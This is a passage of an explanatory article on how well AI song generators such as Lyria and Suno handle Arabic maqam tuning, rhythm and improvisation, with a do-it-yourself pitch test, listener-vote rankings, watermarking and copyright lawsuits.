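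Turkish recordings would also be a poor substitute for Arab ones. In Turkish theory, the third of Rast is about 385 cents above the tonic, nearer to a piano E than to the Egyptian E half-flat, so a model that learned Rast from Turkish recordings would sound wrong to Egyptian listeners.

In *Bias beyond Borders*, Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial services, including Suno's older v4 but not Lyria. They wrote style descriptions and lyrics based on 9,300 artists from 79 countries, generated songs from them, and measured how far the songs were from those artists' real recordings. On one version of this measure, where lower is better, Suno scored 10.2 for North America, 15.2 for Western Asia and 21.8 for Northern Africa. The other three services had similar gaps. When the researchers asked Suno for ghazal, a form of sung poetry, its songs were closer to real pop than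 to real ghazal.

The numbers don't isolate tuning, since a generated song can also differ from a real one in its drums, voice or recording quality. The measurements may also be biased, because researchers use other neural networks to compare the recordings. *Universal Music Representations?* (2025) found clear signs of Western bias in five audio models across six collections of world music. A tool that barely distinguishes Egyptian from Iraqi singing could exaggerate Suno's failure or hide it. The claim that ghazal drifts towards pop is easier to believe, because the researchers published examples that human listeners had confirmed.

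### The "physics" of the oud and the qanun

Alanbatnews claims that Lyria focuses on the "physics of the instrument". A plucked string vibrates at its main frequency and at overtones, which are higher frequencies close to whole multiples of it. For the D at 293.7 Hz, the first three overtones are near 587, 881 and 1,175 Hz. The highest overtones usually die away first, so the note starts bright and becomes mellower. The wooden body strengthens some frequencies more than others, which helps a listener tell an oud from a guitar.

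The qanun has three strings for each note, and small tuning differences between them give the instrument its shimmer. If two of the strings differ by 2 cents near that D, their frequencies are about a third of a hertz apart, and the note swells and fades about once every three seconds.

A physical model calculates such behaviour from a description of the string. One well-known method, the Karplus-Strong algorithm, fills a short loop with random values and plays it repeatedly, averaging neighbouring values on every pass. For the half-flat E at a sample rate of 44.1 kHz, the loop is about 138 values long. The averaging damps the high overtones first, much as friction does in a real string.

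Lyria 3 doesn't need an equation for a string, because it learned from real recordings. High overtones fade quickly in every plucked note, so a model can learn to reproduce the pattern. If Lyria 3 had let them ring too long during training, its output would have differed from the recording, and training would have corrected it. Google's model card doesn't mention any simulation of instruments. "Physics" is best understood as praise for a realistic sound.

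Realism is also hard to judge. *Noise2Music* (2023), a paper on an earlier diffusion model for music, warns that samples may sound authentic to people outside a tradition because recognising the nuances takes a trained ear. Software can also miss these differences. Du and colleagues found that the automatic tagger they used to identify instruments had no category for the oud, so it may have labelled plucked strings as a cello.

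Each group of strings on a qanun has between five and 17 small metal levers that change its pitch slightly. The player flips them with one hand while continuing the melody with the other. Moving from Rast on C to Nahawand on C, for example, requires lowering the E half-flat to E-flat. If a generated qanun keeps the same seven notes throughout, its strings may still sound beautiful, but a qanun player would notice the lack of lever changes and a general listener would not.

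### Rhythmic cycles

Arab music organises rhythm in repeating cycles. According to *Maqam Ajam*, an online introduction to the subject, a cycle combines low drum strokes, higher and drier ones, and rests, and can last from three beats to more than a hundred. Players call the low stroke *dum* and the high one *tak*.

The *samai thaqil* cycle has ten beats. In its basic form, the drummer plays dum on beat 1, tak on 4, dum on 6 and 7, and tak on 8, and leaves the other beats empty or decorates them. At 120 of these beats a minute, one cycle lasts five seconds, so a 30-second Lyria clip would hold six cycles, enough to hear whether the pattern repeats every ten beats or changes to a more familiar eight.

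Bozkurt's list of cycles from the 1932 recordings includes some with 7, 13, 14 and 19 beats, which most pop listeners rarely hear. A common dance rhythm such as *maqsum* fits a four-beat bar, so a generator can produce a lively Egyptian pop song without showing that it can handle a ten-beat cycle. Alanbatnews mentions complex rhythms as a challenge but reports nothing further about them. Du and colleagues provide no evidence on them either, because they fixed their percussion at four beats in a bar.

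### Taqasim and what musicians miss

Musicians usually play a *taqsim* (the singular of *taqasim*) without a fixed beat. Alanbatnews blames the models' weak improvisation on statistical patterns, but human improvisers also learn by absorbing patterns. Abu Shumays says he learned short phrases by imitating other musicians, recalls them as if they were words, and combines them into new melodies. He denies that the brain does this through statistics, but his account does not rule out a machine that learns phrases from recordings.

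His account suggests that the phrases and changes of jins in a maqam follow no simple rule, so a musician has to learn them one by one. A model with few examples of Rast therefore can't work out the ones it hasn't seen from its knowledge of the major scale. It would probably fill the gaps with phrases from elsewhere, and the result might sound like a foreign tune even with perfect quarter tones.

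*Between Oud and Algorithm* (Osho-Williams, 2026), an article in the American University in Cairo's magazine, describes other concerns raised by musicians in Cairo. Ashraf Fouad, who teaches Arab music at the university, said that performers often changed the maqam and melody of a *qasida*, a long poem, because the words and the "interaction on stage" mattered most. A generator that finishes its song before anyone hears it cannot respond to an audience, whatever data it was trained on.

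Wael ElMahallawy, who chairs the university's arts department and teaches the qanun, fears that relying on AI to learn the maqam system will make music repetitive and erode its identity. But he used AI for the backing tracks of a Ramadan series, playing the lead piano and qanun parts himself, and he uses Suno or another program to separate vocals from instruments. The composer Amr Mostafa, who used AI for part of a song released in December 2025, said that a good prompt gives something unique but that the software is "recycling music you've heard before".

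The two expert musicians who played with Du and colleagues' system complained that the accompaniment kept its own steady tempo instead of following their playing. This was partly by design, since Lyria RealTime can't change tempo without restarting, but it is a serious fault in music where a soloist may choose how long to linger on a note.

None of these people was comparing Lyria 3 with Suno, so their remarks can't show which is better. They do suggest that musicians may care less about string resonance, which Alanbatnews emphasized, than about phrasing and response.

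### A pitch test that anyone could run

With free software and a few evenings, a tester can check whether either product plays the half-flat third of Rast. The prompt should ask for a single instrument, such as "Solo oud taqsim in maqam Rast on C, Egyptian style, free rhythm", because most pitch trackers follow one melody at a time. It is better not to list unwanted instruments. When Du and colleagues prompted Lyria RealTime to leave out certain instruments, including cello, their tagger detected cello slightly more often than before.

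1. **Generate.** Make ten clips with each product and keep all of them, since the results vary from one clip to the next.
2. **Track the pitch.** The free Librosa library includes pYIN, a method that estimates the frequency of a melody. At one reading every 10 milliseconds, a 30-second clip gives up to 3,000 readings.
3. **Find the home note.** Bozkurt and an assistant marked a passage in each recording where the musician clearly played it. Bozkurt then sorted the pitch readings, discarded the lowest and highest thirds and averaged the rest. Automatic methods can choose a note a fourth or fifth away, so it is safer to do this by ear.
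4. **Convert to cents.** Apply the formula to every reading, measuring from the home note, and fold all octaves into one.
5. **Count the held notes.** Draw a histogram, leaving out readings where the pitch is moving quickly. A slide from D to E passes through the half-flat E without stopping there.

Suppose the home note is at 261.0 Hz and the melody often rests at 318.5 Hz. The ratio is 1.220, or about 345 cents, which is within Abu Shumays's range for Rast. Because the interval is measured from the home note, tuning the whole clip slightly high or low doesn't change the result.

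| Third note in the histogram | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A narrow peak between 340 and 360 cents | A half-flat third that would suit Egypt or Syria |
| A narrow peak near 400 cents | The model played a major third |
| A narrow peak near 300 cents | The model played a minor third |
| Separate peaks near 300 and 400 cents | It switched between the two piano notes |
| A broad hump with no clear peak | The tuning never settled |

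For comparison, Bozkurt's dataset includes histograms for the 1932 recordings, measured from the home note in the 64 cases where he and his assistant had marked it. The recordings aren't included, for copyright reasons. Egyptian tuning has changed since 1932, so the tester should also analyse a few modern oud recordings with the same settings. This would check the method too, because if the software can't detect a half-flat third in a good player's Rast, failing to detect one in a Suno or Lyria song doesn't show that the song lacks it.

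The tester should repeat the request with "C major" in place of "maqam Rast". If the two sets of histograms look alike, the model has not used the name of the maqam. In that case, a third request that spells out "C, D, E half-flat, F, G, A, B half-flat" would show whether the model can produce the notes but does not link them to the word "Rast".

Someone who knows the tradition still needs to hear the clips that pass, because a major-scale tune with a lowered third would also pass. An oud player could mark where each clip changes jins and judge whether the phrases before and after the change belong to Rast.

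## Where Lyria and Suno stand among rival music generators

Nobody can now repeat the February comparison in full. Google still offers developers the 30-second Lyria 3 model, but Suno announced in September that it would retire every model older than v6. Newer releases have made several of the February verdicts out of date, though others still hold.

### Lyria after the 30-second clip

In March, Google raised the limit from 30 seconds to three minutes with Lyria 3 Pro, which also lets users ask for intros, verses, choruses and bridges, according to Google's *Lyria 3 Pro*. At 120 beats a minute, a three-minute track has 90 bars, compared with 15 in a 30-second track, which is enough for two or three verses with a chorus after each. Paying Gemini subscribers got the longer tracks first. More users got them on 9 April, according to Google's *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini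 app* (2026).

The March release also included an API for complete songs, as Alanbatnews had predicted, and businesses got a preview on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI models.

Google released Lyria 3.5 in stages. It acquired ProducerAI in February and renamed it Flow Music in April, as Music Business Worldwide reports, and added the new model there on 29 July. The model reached the API on 3 September and the Gemini app a day later, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. App users can choose vocal or instrumental music and short or longer tracks, according to Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026). The model is open to all Gemini users worldwide, so people who could make only 30 seconds of music in February can now make a song. In November, Google still described Lyria 3.5 as its most advanced music model.

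How much a user can edit depends on the Google product. 易 (2026) reported on the Chinese site 3DM, in *谷歌发布Lyria 3.5 AI音乐生成模型 聚焦人声与创作控制*, that Flow Music can change one passage, rewrite or translate lyrics, swap instruments, and adjust the voice, drums and bass separately. The API has no such tools. Google advises developers to test ideas on the 30-second model before requesting a full song.

Developers can now use timestamps in the prompt to do what Alanbatnews wanted from "Add Section". In a single request, they can open a song with a solo oud and bring in the singer at 0:30.

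### Suno after v5

Suno released v5.5 on 26 March with three features called Voices, Custom Models and My Taste, according to the list of company posts beside *Suno raises $400M+ Series D at a $5.4B Valuation* (Shulman, 2026). Version 5.5 was Suno's main model for less than six months.

On 9 September Suno replaced it with three models. Subscribers get v6, the flagship, and v6-wild, which Suno describes as less predictable and more varied. Free users get v6-mini, a faster and more efficient version.

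The main practical change is in editing. In February, subscribers fixed a song by regenerating a passage. With v6 they can describe the change in ordinary language. In one of Suno's examples, the word "love" is replaced with "light" while the rest of the song stays the same. Suno's examples are all in English, but if this also works in Arabic, a songwriter who hears *kalbi* ("my dog") for *qalbi* ("my heart") could correct that word without losing a good performance.

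Suno agreed to retire its older models in its November 2025 settlement with Warner Music Group, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026). Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* links the retirement to the scraped recordings used to train those models. The two accounts are compatible, but the settlement came months before the July report on the hack.

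The retirement matters for Arabic because Suno's expressive Arabic singing most plausibly came from music it gathered from the open internet. Suno trained v6 on different data, and Warner chose which of its recordings to provide, as Suno's chief product officer Jack Brody explained in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. Neither company has said how many of those recordings are in Arabic.

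Brody argued that much of what improves a model is "actually not the data it is trained on", and pointed to technical advances and tuning on users' preferences. Suno records which of two versions of a song a user prefers and learns from the choice. This could preserve much of the model's general singing ability, but it would help less with Egyptian vowels if few of those users were listening to Egyptian songs. The February praise for Suno's Arabic may therefore not apply to v6, which would need a new test.

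### The rivals

Udio is the service whose "Add Section" button Alanbatnews apparently attributed to Lyria. After settling a lawsuit from Universal Music Group in October 2025, it adopted what the industry calls a walled garden, in which users can't download their songs or distribute them elsewhere. This rules Udio out for musicians who need a file, however good it sounds. Suno resisted the walled-garden model, though it now limits how many songs subscribers can download each month.

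ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices, and MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, both offer song generators to developers. TeamDay's *Best AI Music Generation Models 2026*, a vendor's comparison of older versions, called them the practical choices for anyone who needed an API. It listed ElevenLabs at $0.80 a minute and MiniMax Music 2.5 at $0.035 a song. Lyria 3.5 costs $0.08 a song through the API, which has no free tier, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation. If ElevenLabs has not changed its rate, a three-minute song from it would cost $2.40, 30 times Google's price.

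Suno is harder to build into other software. The reseller Apiframe offers functions for extending songs, adding vocals and extracting stems through its *Suno API*, but labels the service "Not an official Suno endpoint". On Suno's own site, a Pro subscription cost $8 a month in June, or 1.6 cents a song for someone who used every credit to make 500 songs. Few people make that many in a month, and the download limit may stop them from keeping that many.

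Among open models, ACE-Step 1.5 and HeartMuLa have the most useful published comparisons with Suno, though only with versions that Suno has since retired. People can run both open models on their own hardware without paying per song.

**Song generators as of December 2026** (a dash means that no reliable current detail is available)

| | Length | Vocals | Editing | Downloads | API access and price |
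|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyria 3.5 | 30 seconds to 3 minutes | Yes | In Flow Music, but not through the API | Yes | Official API at $0.08 a song; free in Gemini |
| Suno v6 | Up to 8 minutes with v5; no new limit announced | Yes | Plain-language changes to a section or a single word | Monthly cap for subscribers | Unofficial resellers; free plan, or Pro from $8 a month in June |
| Udio | Grows by up to 32 seconds at a time | Yes | Added intros, sections and outros | No | Unofficial resellers |
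| ElevenLabs, Eleven Music v2.5 | — | Yes | — | Yes, through the API | API; $0.80 a minute for an older version |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | — | Yes | — | Yes, through the API | API; $0.035 a song for version 2.5 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 and HeartMuLa | At least 90 seconds with an earlier ACE-Step | Yes | — | Yes, on the user's own computer | Open models with no charge per song |

Google has by far the widest reach. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. Axios reports that more than 100 million people have used Suno at least once and that more than two million pay for it. Most Gemini users probably never make a song, so Suno may still have more users who make music.

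### How the blind rankings work

Blind votes give the best public evidence of which models people prefer. *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, collects these votes. An evaluator listens to at least ten seconds of each of two tracks that different models made from the same prompt, then chooses one. The site hides the models' names until the evaluator has voted. Visitors to the site can vote too, but only votes from the company's own vetted evaluators count towards the scores.

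The procedure avoids several problems of an informal test. Each model, including Suno, makes only one track per prompt. The company brings all tracks to a similar loudness and converts them to the same MP3 format at 44.1 kHz, which removes any advantage Lyria might gain from WAV files. It asks every model for about three minutes of music, or the nearest length the model allows.

The ten-second minimum is a weakness. An evaluator who votes that early can judge the recording and, if the singing has started, the voice, but can't know whether the chorus returns. The scores are therefore better evidence about sound and first appeal than about song structure.

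Artificial Analysis turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference between the two strengths. It then rescales the strengths to resemble Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that listeners prefer model A to model B is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

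where *R* is a model's score. In the ranking for songs with vocals, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, Suno v6 had 1,144 points and Lyria 3.5 had 1,051 on 3 November 2026. The gap is 93 points, and 10 to the power of −93/400 is about 0.585. Dividing 1 by 1.585 gives 0.63, so listeners should prefer Suno v6 in about 63% of pairs.

The last column below shows the same calculation for the other models. The standard factor of 400 is an assumption, because the company describes its scale only as "Elo-like" in its methodology.

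| Model | Vocal score, 3 November 2026 | 95% margin | Expected wins against Lyria 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1,144 | ±18 | 63% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1,132 | ±18 | 61% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1,102 | ±18 | 57% |
| Mureka V9 | 1,063 | ±18 | 52% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1,051 | ±18 | — |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1,048 | ±18 | 50% |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1,016 | ±18 | 45% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1,000 | Fixed reference point | 43% |

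Each model's score is based on more than 3,000 samples, so Suno's lead over Lyria is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two margins of error are independent, Suno's true win rate against Lyria is between about 60% and 66%. The lead is still modest, because listeners would prefer Lyria's song in more than a third of pairs. A newsroom that compared only ten pairs would find Lyria tied or ahead about 29% of the time.

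In this ranking, Suno's free model, v6-mini, beats Lyria 3.5 and scores so close to the flagship, v6, that their margins of error overlap. A tester who pays for neither product therefore no longer hears a much weaker version of Suno.

Google's upgrade is harder to detect. Lyria 3.5 scored only three points more than Lyria 3 Pro, despite the promised improvement in vocals. Listeners cast a single vote for the whole song, so they may have noticed better singing but disliked something else. The result doesn't rule out better pronunciation, particularly in languages the test may not cover.

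Mureka, a song generator that the February article did not mention, ranked between Lyria and Suno. It is also worth trying for anyone choosing a model for its general vocal quality in late 2026.

### Instrumentals and Arabic prompts

An older edition of Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, from 23 September 2026, gives little support to Alanbatnews' recommendation of Lyria for instrumental pieces. The ranking used public votes and did not yet include Suno v6. Mureka V9 led with 1,177 points, followed by Suno v5.5 with 1,171. Lyria 3 Pro had 1,102 and Lyria 3.5 had 1,085. These scores can't be compared with those in the vocal table because this edition used Lyria 2 as its reference point.

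In the older edition, Suno v5, the subscribers' model, scored 1,137, enough to win about 55% of pairs against Lyria 3 Pro. Suno v4.5, a close relative of the free model, scored 1,065, so Lyria 3 Pro would have won about 55% of pairs against it. Two careful reviewers in February, one with a Suno subscription and one without, could therefore have reached opposite verdicts on instrumentals. Lyria 3 Pro is only a stand-in here, because the ranking has no score for the 30-second model that Gemini used that month.

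None of these scores measures how well a model handles Arabic. The methodology doesn't mention the language of the prompts, and its example genres are pop, hip-hop, electronic, classical and jazz. Users may have submitted some Arabic requests, but the company publishes no separate Arabic ranking. It also has the models write their own lyrics, so the scores don't measure whether a model follows the diacritics in a songwriter's text.

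*Music Arena* (2025), an academic project, might help compare the generators on Arabic songs. Users write their own prompts, compare two anonymous results and vote. The project uses a language model to determine which generators can handle each prompt, since only some can sing supplied lyrics. It regularly publishes the data behind its leaderboard, so a researcher could pick out the Arabic prompts and count how often each model won. If there were few Arabic prompts, the result would be no more reliable than a newsroom's test of ten pairs.

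### Watermarks and filters

Alanbatnews called Lyria safer for professionals because of Google's SynthID watermark, which Google has kept in every later version of the model. In August 2026, Suno committed to watermarking and to fingerprinting, which recognises a recording by comparing its features with a database. Google was about six months ahead, but the two companies now have similar policies.

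Google's checker finds only Google's watermark, as PPC Land points out, so a broadcaster who uploads a Suno song to Gemini can't treat a negative result as proof that people made it. An inaudible mark may also not be enough for publication in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required some publishers and advertisers to label AI-generated content visibly, depending on the content and who publishes it.

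Filters matter more to a professional, because they can stop a song from copying somebody else's. Google compares Lyria's output with existing content and now also blocks API requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics. A developer who asks for Umm Kulthum's voice may therefore get a refusal, whereas the February app was supposed to produce a song in a similar mood. Suno blocks prompts that ask for the likeness of a known artist or song and screens uploaded recordings and lyrics for unauthorized use. Neither company has published how often a close copy gets past its filters.

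### Lawsuits and licences

Suno has many more legal disputes than Google's music service. Universal, Sony and Warner sued it in June 2024 over how it trained its models. Warner settled and became a partner, but the other two are still suing. On 25 August 2026 they added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. In its reply, Suno admitted that it had used a downloading program to get training audio from YouTube, but disputed the labels' right to bring the claim.

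Music Business Worldwide also lists cases brought by collecting societies in Denmark and Canada and by the publisher Round Hill Music, which says its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists accuse Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses, a claim Suno calls meritless.

Suno lost a lawsuit on 31 July 2026. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, had sued over the use of its members' songs. The Munich I Regional Court ordered Suno to stop copying six musical works for training in the United States, to stop storing them in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany. It set a penalty of €250,000 for each breach.

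The German court applied American copyright law to the training and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the ruling also covered outputs. The court's reading of fair use doesn't bind American judges, who will decide the Universal and Sony case.

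Suno withdrew its earlier models less than six weeks after the ruling. It trained their replacement, v6, on licensed Warner recordings and has begun adding music from BMG and from artists at the distributor Believe. Brody said the training data contained nothing from Universal or Sony and that the partners would receive a share of Suno's revenue. If his account is accurate, v6 avoids the most obvious objection to its predecessors. However, a large award of damages for the earlier copying could still affect the service that subscribers depend on.

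Google also faces a lawsuit, filed in March 2026 by independent musicians who accuse it of training Lyria 3 on recordings from YouTube without permission or payment. Their complaint alleges that Google copied at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music. In June, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the musicians had licensed their work to it by uploading it to YouTube. It also called the claim that it had trained on their particular recordings an "unsupported hypothesis".

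Google has never identified the music it used for training. It says only that it and YouTube had the right to use the material under their terms of service, agreements with partners and the law. A musician who uploaded a song to reach listeners may not have expected those terms to cover training a song generator, but the terms may still allow it.

### Is Lyria the safer choice for professionals?

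In February there was a reasonable case for Lyria, though it depended little on the watermark. Google claimed a right to use its training material, and the musicians had not yet sued. Suno was fighting two of the largest record companies over models it was still selling.

The choice of generator could also affect how a musician released a song. In April 2026, Believe stopped distributing music made with Suno, so musicians could no longer use it to get those songs onto streaming services. In May it began offering Google's Flow Music to its artists, including those at TuneCore, its distribution service for independent musicians. During that period, Lyria was the safer choice for anyone releasing music through Believe.

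Believe changed its policy in September. Songs from Suno's new models will become eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. Musicians can't assume that the agreement covers finished songs made with v5.

By December, a professional's choice between Lyria and Suno depends on which risk worries them most. Suno has named licensors for v6, while Google has not identified its training music. Google faces fewer lawsuits and has more money to survive losing one. No published evidence shows that either generator is more likely to produce a melody that resembles an existing song, and a licence to train on Warner's recordings does not include permission to release a copy of one.

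Ownership is uncertain too. Suno's terms assign its rights in a song to the subscriber who made it but don't guarantee that copyright exists in the song. An advertiser who needs to stop competitors from using the same jingle should get legal advice before relying on a generated track.
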